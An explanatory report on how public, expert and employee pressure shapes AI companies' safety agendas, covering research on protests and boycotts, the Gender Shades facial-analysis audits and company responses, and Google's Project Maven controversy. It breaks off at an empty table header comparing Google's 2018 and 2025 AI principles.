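# How public and expert concern changes what AI developers treat as safety problems

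## How outside concern reaches a company, and how to tell whether it mattered

AI companies decide, mostly without legal compulsion, which dangers to look for in their products, what to test before a release, which risks get a team and a budget, and what to tell the public. Users, families of people who were harmed, academic researchers, the companies' own employees, campaign groups, courts and governments try to change those decisions. Sometimes a company changes course afterwards, but that alone doesn't show that the pressure caused the change. Social scientists have studied whether such pressure works for far longer in other firms than in AI firms.

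In 2020, Twitter users began testing whether the program that cropped photographs on the site was racially biased. The company immediately said it was working on the problem, and it later stopped using the program to crop people's pictures. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) treat the quick admission as one reason the remedy could come sooner than in other disputes. Even in this simple case, it is unclear whether Twitter had its own reasons to drop the program, and whether anyone outside the company checked what replaced it.

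A developer's *safety agenda* is the set of dangers it tests for, assigns staff to, writes rules about and will delay a release over. Delaying a release is the most demanding of these, since a company can employ people to study a risk and still ship on schedule whatever they find. *Framing* is how someone describes a danger: what the problem is, who caused it and what would count as fixing it. A critic of Twitter could have said that its cropping program was inaccurate, which a better program would fix, or that users should choose how to crop their own images, which would mean removing the program.

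*Outside pressure* is any attempt by people who do not run the firm to change its agenda. That includes public protest by its own staff, because an engineer who signs an open letter is appealing to people with authority she lacks. It also includes pressure to do less, as when American police unions lobby against bans on facial recognition or a government presses a company to drop a restriction. Firms also help shape what outsiders worry about by publishing research, funding institutes and giving interviews.

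### Attention, standing and leverage

Research on *agenda-setting* starts from the fact that nobody can attend to everything. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the field in 1972, after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues those voters called important very closely matched the ones the news had covered most. The correlation could not show whether the news influenced voters or voters influenced the news, since editors also guess at what voters care about. But Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later showed, in experiments with edited newscasts, that coverage can change which issues viewers consider important.

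Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that social problems compete for limited attention. Every place where a society discusses its problems, such as a front page or a committee's timetable, has a limited carrying capacity, so one problem gains attention partly by displacing another. AI developers presumably face the same limit in testers' hours and in the weeks before a launch. If so, a firm that adds a test after a scandal may take staff away from work on another danger, and a full account of the change has to include any work that was displaced.

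In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood set out *stakeholder salience*, a theory of which outsiders get a company's attention. They argued that managers prioritize a group according to how many of three attributes they see in it: power, legitimacy and urgency. A group has power if it can make the firm do something it would not otherwise do. Its claim is legitimate if society regards it as proper, and urgent if it cannot wait and matters a great deal to the group. According to the theory, managers pay little attention to a group with only one attribute and immediate attention to a group with all three.

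Groups can also gain or lose power, legitimacy and urgency. The parents of an injured child have legitimacy and urgency but almost no power until a court agrees to hear them or an attorney general takes up their complaint. Much of campaigners' work is an attempt to gain the attribute they lack. The theory is more useful for classifying groups than for predicting what a firm will do, and outsiders can rarely check it directly because it depends on what managers perceive.

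David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, used the term *private politics* for campaigns that try to change a company directly, through its reputation, customers or staff, rather than through law. In practice, campaigners mix the two approaches, and a threat of legislation may make a voluntary change attractive.

A company can give in to outside concern by adopting a policy or a vocabulary without changing its daily practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this *decoupling*. They argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt structures because the people around them expect to see them, and then shield the daily work from those structures. This can happen without anyone lying. The person who wrote the policy may mean every word of it while the product team works to the same deadline as before.

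### What protests and boycotts do to ordinary companies

Brayden King, a sociologist of organisations at Northwestern University, and Sarah Soule tried to measure outside pressure in money. They took 342 protests against listed American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990, and asked whether each company's shares then did worse than expected. To get the expected return they used a 239-day period before each protest window and estimated how the company's shares moved with the market. They subtracted that prediction from what happened:

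$AR_t = R_t - (a + bR_{m,t})$

Here $R_t$ is the return on the company's shares on day $t$, $R_{m,t}$ is the return on the whole market that day, and $a$ and $b$ are the estimates from the earlier period. The difference, $AR_t$, is the abnormal return. King and Soule added up the abnormal returns from twenty days before the protest to five days after it, because word of a protest often gets out early.

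The average loss was 1.03 per cent. But some of the protests fell in the same weeks as other company news, such as a lawsuit or an earnings announcement. With those removed, 274 protests remained and the average loss shrank to 0.40 per cent, with a test statistic of −1.90, which is borderline by the usual standards of statistical significance. So the typical protest costs investors little, possibly very little.

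The differences between protests are more informative. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the protest concerned labour and about 5.5 points lower when it concerned consumers. Each extra paragraph in the *New York Times* was associated with a further drop of 0.1 points. Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference. Companies that the press had already covered heavily lost less, which fits the idea that protests lower returns because investors learn something new from them. King and Soule did not examine whether the companies then changed anything.

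For that, King turned to boycotts, which seldom reduce sales. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, he gives two reasons: shoppers stick to their habits, and boycotters are often not customers anyway. Animal-rights activists, for example, were not buying much fried chicken. Yet boycotts do sometimes work. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) summarises his study of 133 boycotts launched against 177 firms between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the boycotts produced a concession. Share prices fell by half a per cent on average after the announcement, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted.

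Media coverage seems to make boycotts effective. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and that this attention had a greater effect when the company's reputation had already declined. Admired companies are vulnerable for a different reason, because they attract more coverage. Boycotts against firms near the top of *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking drew 4.4 times the coverage of boycotts against unranked firms, and King advised the highly ranked firms to concede early.

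There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these figures to AI. First, every boycott in the sample had reached a national newspaper, so the success rate among all boycotts is probably well below a quarter. Second, journalists may give more space to well-founded complaints, which a company might have had to settle anyway. In 2017, King also wondered whether boycotts were becoming less effective, because so many companies were under attack that no single controversy held attention for long.

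Companies can also respond to criticism by publicizing their support for good causes. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) counted "prosocial claims", press releases in which a firm associates itself with a good cause such as disaster relief, education or the environment. They paired 221 boycott targets with 221 large companies that had not faced the boycott, matching them by size, reputation and the number of such claims in the previous six months. The boycotted firms averaged 2.42 claims in the six months before the announcement and 3.37 in the six months after, while the comparison firms' average fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. In a statistical model that also accounted for each firm's overall output of press releases, the boycotted firms' rate of prosocial claims rose by roughly 58 per cent relative to the comparison group.

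McDonnell and King found that companies issued more press releases about good causes after a boycott, but none of the releases mentioned the boycott. There was no significant difference in how often a release announced a donation or in how much money it promised. The response grew by about 12 per cent for each additional newspaper article and was strongest among firms that already publicised good causes. The exception was highly regarded companies with a long record of such publicity, which responded less, perhaps because their executives felt protected. Similarly, a burst of safety announcements after a scandal at an AI developer may show that the company noticed the scandal without showing that it has dealt with the complaint.

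Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a more hopeful finding about symbolic responses. McDonnell, King and Soule followed 300 large American companies between 1993 and 2009. About 22 per cent of the 210 boycotts in those years ended with the company giving in, much the same share as in King's earlier work. The researchers were more interested in two first steps that often followed activism, whether or not a boycott had won its demand. These were forming a committee on social responsibility and publishing a social responsibility report. Over the period, the share of companies with a committee rose from about 13 to 28 per cent, and the share publishing a report rose from almost none to about 26 per cent. The companies that activists targeted most were the most likely to take these steps.

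King argues that such steps tend to last. To write a 200-page report, a company has to hire people who understand the subject, sometimes former activists, and those people then argue for the cause from inside. His example is Nike, which for years denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes. After campus protests in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct for suppliers and began auditing them, and in 2001 it set up a committee and published a report. This is a real objection to treating every new policy as decoupling. But the study counted committees and reports, which are weak evidence about factory workers' pay or safety. Whether a written commitment leads to changes in practice has to be judged case by case, usually some years later.

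### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied disputes over algorithms, which are closer to the subject of this report than boycotts of shoe companies are. They searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted campaigners and other researchers, and selected 40 campaigns in which people asked an organisation to stop building or using an algorithm because of its harms. The systems included chatbots, hiring tools, welfare calculators and police software, and 16 of the campaigns took place outside the United States. The organisation abandoned the system in 24 of the 40 cases.

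That is not a success rate of 60 per cent. Johnson and colleagues chose the cases for variety and for the amount of public documentation, and they stopped adding more once new ones taught them nothing new. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. The value of the study lies in the sequence of events, which they divide into six phases that can overlap, repeat or fail to occur:

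1. *Discovery.* People learn that a system exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it.
2. *Diagnosis.* Critics gather evidence, by testing the system's outputs or by digging into the decisions behind it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
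3. *Dissemination.* Critics take the evidence to a wider audience. Oregon's human services department decided to halt a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about such tools; the work had been under way for four years.
4. *Dialogue.* The owner answers, or tries not to. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive accused her of lying. Other users were outraged, and the executive deleted the comment and retracted it.
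5. *Decision.* The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or drops it, or else a court, regulator or legislature steps in.
6. *Death.* The system goes, but its effects may not. Most owners did not revisit decisions that the algorithm had already made.

Most of the organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice. Lawsuits took years and a lot of money. Lawyers for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement in Idaho. A victory over one user of a product may not affect its maker. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction program PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and carried on.

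Johnson and colleagues compared quick abandonments with slow ones and identified the conditions that seemed to matter. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that officials used on people who did not know about them, because customers could see the product and complain. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to withdraw than programs on which other procedures depended. Early public notice and access for independent testers both helped critics; many organisations cited the Gender Shades audit of commercial facial analysis when they suspended sales or use of facial recognition. Press coverage again sped up abandonment. Private conversations between critics and companies tended to slow it, since nobody else then knew what the company had promised.

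A large AI model does not fall clearly on either side of these lines. The chatbot that millions of people use is a consumer product, but the model underneath it may also run inside thousands of other companies' software, where withdrawing it would be costly. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their phases may not describe generative, multi-purpose systems well.

The most useful warning from Johnson and colleagues is that the reasons owners give for their decisions may not be the real ones. They worked from news reports, court files and public records, and few owners had published any reasons. Those who did usually cited harm, but a company that is losing money on a product has a strong incentive to say it is retiring the product responsibly. Johnson and colleagues suspect that other considerations played a part, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections, and they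 recommend interviewing the people who made the decisions.

### What the public and the experts worry about

So far, "concern" has meant whatever a given campaign was about. The public and the people who build AI have somewhat different worries, so a company that listens to one group may disappoint the other.

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published the most direct comparison of public and expert views. In the second half of 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. Fifty-one per cent of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, against 15 per cent of the experts. The gaps were largest on job losses, about which 56 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of the experts were very or extremely worried, and on people losing touch with one another, where the figures were 57 and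 37 per cent. The two groups were equally worried about bias, at 55 per cent, and the experts were slightly more worried than the public about AI giving people false information. More than half of each group worried more that government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

Experts are calmer on average, but not about everything. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 per cent, and 86 per cent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. People who answer a survey about the dangers of AI may be more worried than those who ignore it, and both polls are now old for a subject that changes so fast. Still, they show that experts and the public share several worries, so it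 is too simple to say that experts fear catastrophe and the public fears for its jobs. A developer that acts on a shared worry could be responding to either group, or to its own staff, who are experts too.

### Judging a case

A company can respond to pressure at four levels, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. *Words.* The company acknowledges a danger or describes it differently. The press releases that McDonnell and King counted belong here.
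2. *Written rules or bodies.* It publishes a policy or sets up a committee. In AI the main example is the *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
3. *Product or operations.* It changes what it sells or how it works: it withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, or adds a test, or holds back a launch.
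4. *An outcome measured by an outsider.* Someone independent finds that the harm has fallen. The best evidence is an *external audit*, a test of the system by people the company neither employs nor directs.

Companies do not have to go through these levels in order. Twitter went from a statement to a change in the product, while Nike started with a code of conduct and expanded from there. A higher level is stronger evidence that something changed, but not of why it changed, and other explanations have to be ruled out at every level.

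A company that changes its practices after outside criticism may already have been planning to. In 2011 shareholder activists asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups. The resolution failed, but within two years the company was using paper cups in its American restaurants. Kellogg Insight presents this as a success for the activists, and it may well be one, but McDonald's could also have made the switch in that time for unrelated reasons. Dated documents can settle the question. A *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, shows what the company said it was testing before a later scandal. Internal plans would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them unless a lawsuit or a leak makes them public.

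A competitor or the law, rather than the campaign, may have forced the company to change. Walmart announced higher starting pay in 2015 after a long campaign by its critics, but minimum-wage measures had also been on the ballot in several states around that time. One test is to look at similar companies that faced no campaign, as McDonnell and King did with their 221 pairs. This is hard to do in AI because only a handful of developers work at the frontier, they watch each other closely, and a scandal at one frightens the rest, which leaves hardly any unaffected companies for comparison. McDonnell and King had a similar problem, so they did not match firms by industry in their main analysis. The timing of a law is easier to check. If every developer makes the same change in the month before a statute takes effect, any influence the campaign had was probably on the legislature.

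Or the company may have raised the concern itself. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, and much of the public argument about that danger followed the announcement. The main clues are who first described the danger in these terms and whether the critics were using the company's own research when they did. Both the company and its critics may have contributed. Employees can raise a worry in private, lose the argument, and win it a year later when a newspaper makes the same point. The newspaper would then get the credit in the public record, though the company could truthfully say it had already been thinking about the problem.

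## Facial analysis: audits that named the companies

In 2017 any programmer could pay Microsoft, IBM or the Chinese company Megvii to analyse photographs of faces. The programmer's software sent a picture through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. It got back a description that included a guess at whether the face was a man's or a woman's. None of the companies stated in its documentation how accurate that guess was on the tests that researchers used.

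Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had worked on an art installation that followed people's head movements. Its commercial face-tracking program worked so poorly on dark skin that a lighter-skinned colleague had to demonstrate it. As MIT News reported in *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Buolamwini, who is black, then submitted photographs of herself to several other programs. Some found no face, and the rest consistently misidentified her gender.

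### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Buolamwini followed up that experience with a study, *Gender Shades* (2018), written with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Developers test a face program on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with known answers. If most of the photographs show white men, a program can score well while failing on other people. *Gender Shades* examined two existing benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other.

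They therefore built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that rank high for the share of women in parliament. They graded each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and a surgical dermatologist settled the final grades. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They labelled each person as a man or a woman based on name, title and appearance. Each of the four combinations of skin and gender made up between 21 and 30 per cent of the set.

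In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the services of Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Then they worked out an error rate for each subgroup $S$ separately:

$\text{err}(S) = \dfrac{\text{faces in } S \text{ that the program gave the wrong gender}}{\text{faces in } S \text{ that the program processed}}$

The programs classified between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of the whole benchmark correctly, but their error rates varied widely by skin type and gender. Each program misclassified no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the programs were wrong about 47 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

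Bad photographs might have caused this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking only at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting, resolution comparable to Europe's and 437 members with a wide range of skin types. On those portraits, Microsoft's program made no mistakes with men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. Photograph quality can't be the whole explanation, and skin colour may not be the whole explanation either, because the companies' training data could also have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender.

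### Private notice, then names

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper, with company names removed, to the three companies. They were following a custom from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before telling the public. The *New York Times* published the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February.

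Earlier audits had often hidden the vendors' names or focused on a single company. Naming three competitors in the same table gave each a reason to fear that the others would fix the problem first. A graduate student has no power over IBM, as stakeholder theory defines power, but a customer choosing between IBM and Microsoft has some, and the table let that customer compare the two companies.

Gebru was working at Microsoft Research by the time the paper appeared, and Microsoft had the best scores. But she did the work as a student at Stanford, and the paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the benchmark.

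### The second measurement

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a repeat of the test on 21 August 2018. By then all three original companies had released new versions of their services. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist then at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini used the same portraits and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon (whose service is called Rekognition) and Kairos (a small American firm).

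The table gives the error gap, meaning the error rate of the worst-served subgroup minus that of the best-served one.

| Company | Named in February 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Change in points | New version after private notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | yes | 34.4 | 16.71 | −17.7 | 66 days |
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8 | 1.52 | −19.3 | 189 days |
| Face++ | yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | −30.1 | 190 days |
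| Amazon | no | unknown | 31.37 | unknown | – |
| Kairos | no | unknown | 22.50 | unknown | – |

These changes are in percentage points, although Raji and Buolamwini write them with a per cent sign. IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women fell from 34.7 to 16.97 per cent, a drop of 17.7 points, which cut the rate by about half. Microsoft's drop was only slightly bigger in points, but it cut the error rate by more than nine-tenths.

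Every company's program still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women. Amazon's misclassified 31.37 per cent of them and Kairos's 22.50 per cent, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

These falls are too large to be explained by chance. The benchmark contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so an error rate near 35 per cent has a margin of roughly six points either way. The companies also didn't achieve the improvement by doing worse on other people, since overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. But the formula excludes faces the programs failed to detect. Buolamwini's own trouble had begun with programs that could not find her face, so the figures may understate how often the programs failed darker-skinned users, both before and after the improvements.

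### What the comparison can prove

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had moved the named companies to act. To show that naming made the difference, one would want the kind of comparison with untargeted firms that McDonnell and King made for boycotts:

$\text{effect} = (T_{2018} - T_{2017}) - (C_{2018} - C_{2017})$

Here $T$ is the error rate at a named company and $C$ is the rate at an unnamed one. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the benchmark in 2017, so $C_{2017}$ is missing and the effect cannot be calculated. The whole industry may have improved in the fifteen months between the two tests, which is a long time in computer vision. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they did not know how fast the unnamed companies had progressed.

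Industry-wide progress probably doesn't fully explain why the named companies improved. Among them, IBM had the smallest fall in its error rate on darker-skinned women, at 17.7 percentage points. If Amazon had improved by as much without being named, its error rate for this group would have been about 49 per cent in 2017, no better than random guessing. None of the three companies tested that year had an error rate that high for darker-skinned women as a whole. The argument rests mostly on Amazon, because Kairos would have needed a starting error rate of about 40 per cent, which is poor but believable.

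The two unnamed companies were also an odd comparison group. The researchers picked Amazon after its sales to police became public, and Kairos because its founder had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos was therefore already under some of the pressure that the comparison was supposed to help measure.

IBM's new version is the hardest to credit to the audit. It came out in the same month as the public naming and only 66 days after the private notice, and companies don't usually rebuild a product that quickly. Ruchir Puri, then chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the work had taken eight to nine months and was not "specifically a response to her paper". That would mean it began around May or June 2017, half a year before the notice. He also said that IBM had chosen to address the questions Buolamwini raised, including her benchmark. A company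 has an interest in saying that it was already fixing a problem, but if Puri's dates are right, the notice can have affected only when IBM released the new model and what it tested the model on. The timing fits the audit better at Microsoft and Face++, which took more than six months and released new versions within a day of each other.

The companies could also have tuned their programs to this particular set of faces, a possibility Raji and Buolamwini raised. The researchers had not given the benchmark to any company, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites, and IBM rebuilt its own version of the test. Raji and Buolamwini returned to the limits of narrow audits in *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (2023), an updated version of their paper.

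Despite these doubts, the case is unusually well documented. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, also looked at audits by journalists, regulators and law firms, and found that only some of the audits led to changes in a product or policy. *Gender Shades* became famous partly because it led to such changes, so it's a poor guide to what future audits will achieve.

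### How the companies answered

Microsoft and IBM both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Both said their programs had learned from too few dark-skinned faces and that more varied photographs would correct the problem. In the spring of 2018, Microsoft set up Aether, an internal committee on AI ethics, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency. Megvii said little that reached the English-language press, so it is unclear what the company told Chinese customers. Kairos's founder wrote that the subject mattered to him personally as a member of a minority.

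The day after the press reported the second audit in January 2019, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that facial *analysis*, which guesses attributes such as gender, is a separate technology from facial *recognition*, which matches a face to a person, and that errors in one don't measure the accuracy of the other. He added that the researchers had tested a version that predated large improvements Amazon made in November 2018, and that they had not disclosed a confidence threshold, the score below which a user disregards the program's answer. Amazon recommended that police use a threshold of 99 per cent. Wood also reported that Amazon's own test, on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy.

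Buolamwini answered within days, as Biometric Update reported in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She pointed out that customers often keep using old versions and asked how many had moved to the new one. She also said that a program can be highly confident and wrong, and that facial analysis matters to policing too, because police could use a guess at gender to narrow a search. Outsiders could not judge the result of Amazon's test, she argued, because the company had not described the photographs in it.

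Wood was right that a gender error rate doesn't measure how often a system will identify the wrong suspect. But in December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on 189 recognition algorithms and found a similar pattern in the task he considered relevant. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST did not test Amazon's system. Wood had written that the institute could not download it, though he offered to work with NIST on a solution.

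His argument about thresholds is weaker than it looks. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent on darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent. Most of that difference seems to come from IBM counting only answers with a confidence above 99 per cent, which leaves out the difficult faces. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but fell to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would have excluded more of the women the audit was about. Police also did not necessarily use a threshold. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which Amazon held up as a model customer, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

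In April 2019 a group of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, publicly sided with Buolamwini. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) quotes them as saying that bias in facial analysis is a reason to worry about facial recognition, especially where mistakes can harm people. Amazon was defending its product but may already have fixed it by then.

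### The tasks nobody had audited

For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai, an American company. They examined five tasks using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups. On the gender task, the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups was 0.25 points at Microsoft, 0.50 at Amazon and 19.10 at Clarifai.

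The gap nearly disappeared on a new set of faces, which suggests that Microsoft and Amazon had not simply tuned their programs to the parliamentarians. This is also the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for Amazon, whose gap fell from 31.37 points in August 2018 to half a point fourteen months later, though on different photographs. The cause remains unclear. Amazon's November 2018 update came before the second audit was public, and a few months after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had embarrassed the company with its own test.

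Microsoft and Amazon had larger gaps on every other task. The widest were for age, at 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the task the auditors measured. If so, that matters to anyone who hopes to change a developer's safety agenda by testing its products.

Another possible explanation is that guessing age is harder than guessing gender. Microsoft's program guessed age to within eight years for 74 per cent of the photographs and got gender right for 99.9 per cent, which left no room for a large gap between subgroups on gender. Amazon's program also had a gap of only 0.75 points in detecting faces, a task that neither *Gender Shades* nor its sequel had scored. But Clarifai's 19-point gap on gender shows that a company no audit had named could still do badly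 on the easier task in late 2019. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single unaudited company and 20 people in each subgroup. Four of the six researchers worked at Google, a competitor that they did not test.

Raji and colleagues had a deeper worry about trying to make the programs more accurate. To make a program work on more kinds of face, a company needs photographs of more kinds of people. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users had never agreed to help train facial recognition. A program that sorts everyone into male or female can also harm transgender people even when its error rate is low, so making it more accurate may not be the right goal.

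### From error rates to police sales

Better data will fix a program that makes more mistakes on black women, but it may make it easier for police to identify anyone who walks past a camera. Buolamwini had been concerned about both problems from the start, since *Gender Shades* already discussed police searches, but the companies had mostly addressed the first.

In 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition program, to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and the program wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU's confidence threshold of 80 per cent was too low. Amazon's Matt Wood argued, GeekWire reported, that people shouldn't throw away an oven because someone might set the temperature wrong. Shareholders and Amazon employees also asked the company to stop selling to police.

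In her January 2019 reply, *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini (2019) wrote that police could abuse the technology "regardless of accuracy" and told Amazon to stop supplying it for policing and government surveillance. Four months later, in written testimony for the House hearing *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, she asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption until the law provided safeguards (Buolamwini, 2019). She still cited evidence about errors, such as a 91 per cent false-match rate at the South Wales police in Britain, but no longer sought a better program as the remedy. The week before the hearing, San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition.

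In 2019 the companies did not go as far as she did. Amazon kept selling to police. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned about mass surveillance and wanted regulation, but Biometric Update quotes him as saying a ban on all government use would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect".

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress it was leaving the general facial recognition business. On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's facial recognition for a year. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a law to govern it.

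The protests almost certainly determined the timing, since no new error rate had come out that month and two years of audits had not persuaded Amazon to stop. IBM's move then gave its competitors an extra reason to follow. The audits had identified something specific the companies could give up, and Johnson and colleagues found that many organisations cited *Gender Shades*. The cost to the companies was probably modest, since police contracts were a tiny part of their business.

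This changed what the companies sold, but nobody outside them has measured whether it reduced the harm. Police departments could still buy from suppliers such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match, the first publicly known American case of its kind. None of the three companies had made the software. In October 2019, the US government restricted exports to Megvii, whose accuracy had improved the most, alleging that its technology helped the Chinese state watch Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii rejected the allegation.

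The pledges outlasted the protests, though each pledge has limits. A company can change its terms of service without announcing it, and the clearest evidence of the three companies' policies dates from 2023 and 2024, so their policies in late 2026 are less certain.

By its own definition, IBM has kept out of general-purpose facial recognition. But in 2023 it took a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, with face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the platform was not a general-purpose product and did not break its promise.

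Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in May 2021. Its terms prohibit police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that the pause was still in effect and that Rekognition has many uses besides comparing faces.

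Microsoft has tightened its rules the most. In 2022 it began vetting customers for its face service and announced that it would withdraw the features that guess a person's emotions, age and gender, even though it had cut the error gap on gender to 1.52 points in 2018. In 2024, when Congress had still not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for, the company also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

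## Military use: staff protest at Google and government pressure on Anthropic

Google's employees pushed the company out of a military contract two years before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their sales to the police. In 2026, by contrast, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drop two limits on what the armed forces could do with them, and it penalised the company for refusing. The department now calls itself the Department of War, but most people still call it the Pentagon.

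### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would mark objects such as vehicles in the footage. Google began supplying some of that software later that year, and most of its employees learned of it only when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google responded that the software flagged images for a human to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

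Many employees rejected that distinction, because officers could use a vehicle's location to bomb it. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. By the middle of May, nearly 4,000 employees, under 5 per cent of the workforce, had signed the letter, and about a dozen people had resigned.

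On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek to renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which included a list of applications the company would not pursue. He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

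The staff protest very probably caused the decision on Maven. Greene had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, a small sum for Google to give up, but internal emails leaked to the press that spring showed that managers hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year. In one email, Fei-Fei Li, a senior AI scientist at Google Cloud, urged colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the deal. So Google's managers had foreseen a public outcry and gone ahead anyway. They changed course after their engineers objected, at a time when large technology firms were competing to hire people with the same skills.

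The principles' later effects are harder to determine. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, but also that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job, which might have been reason enough to withdraw. Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Google had changed its written rules and its operations, but no outsider has shown that this changed how the military used drones.

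### The pledges Google removed

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of the principles without the list of applications it would not pursue.

| Subject | What Google said in 2018 that it would not pursue | What it said in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
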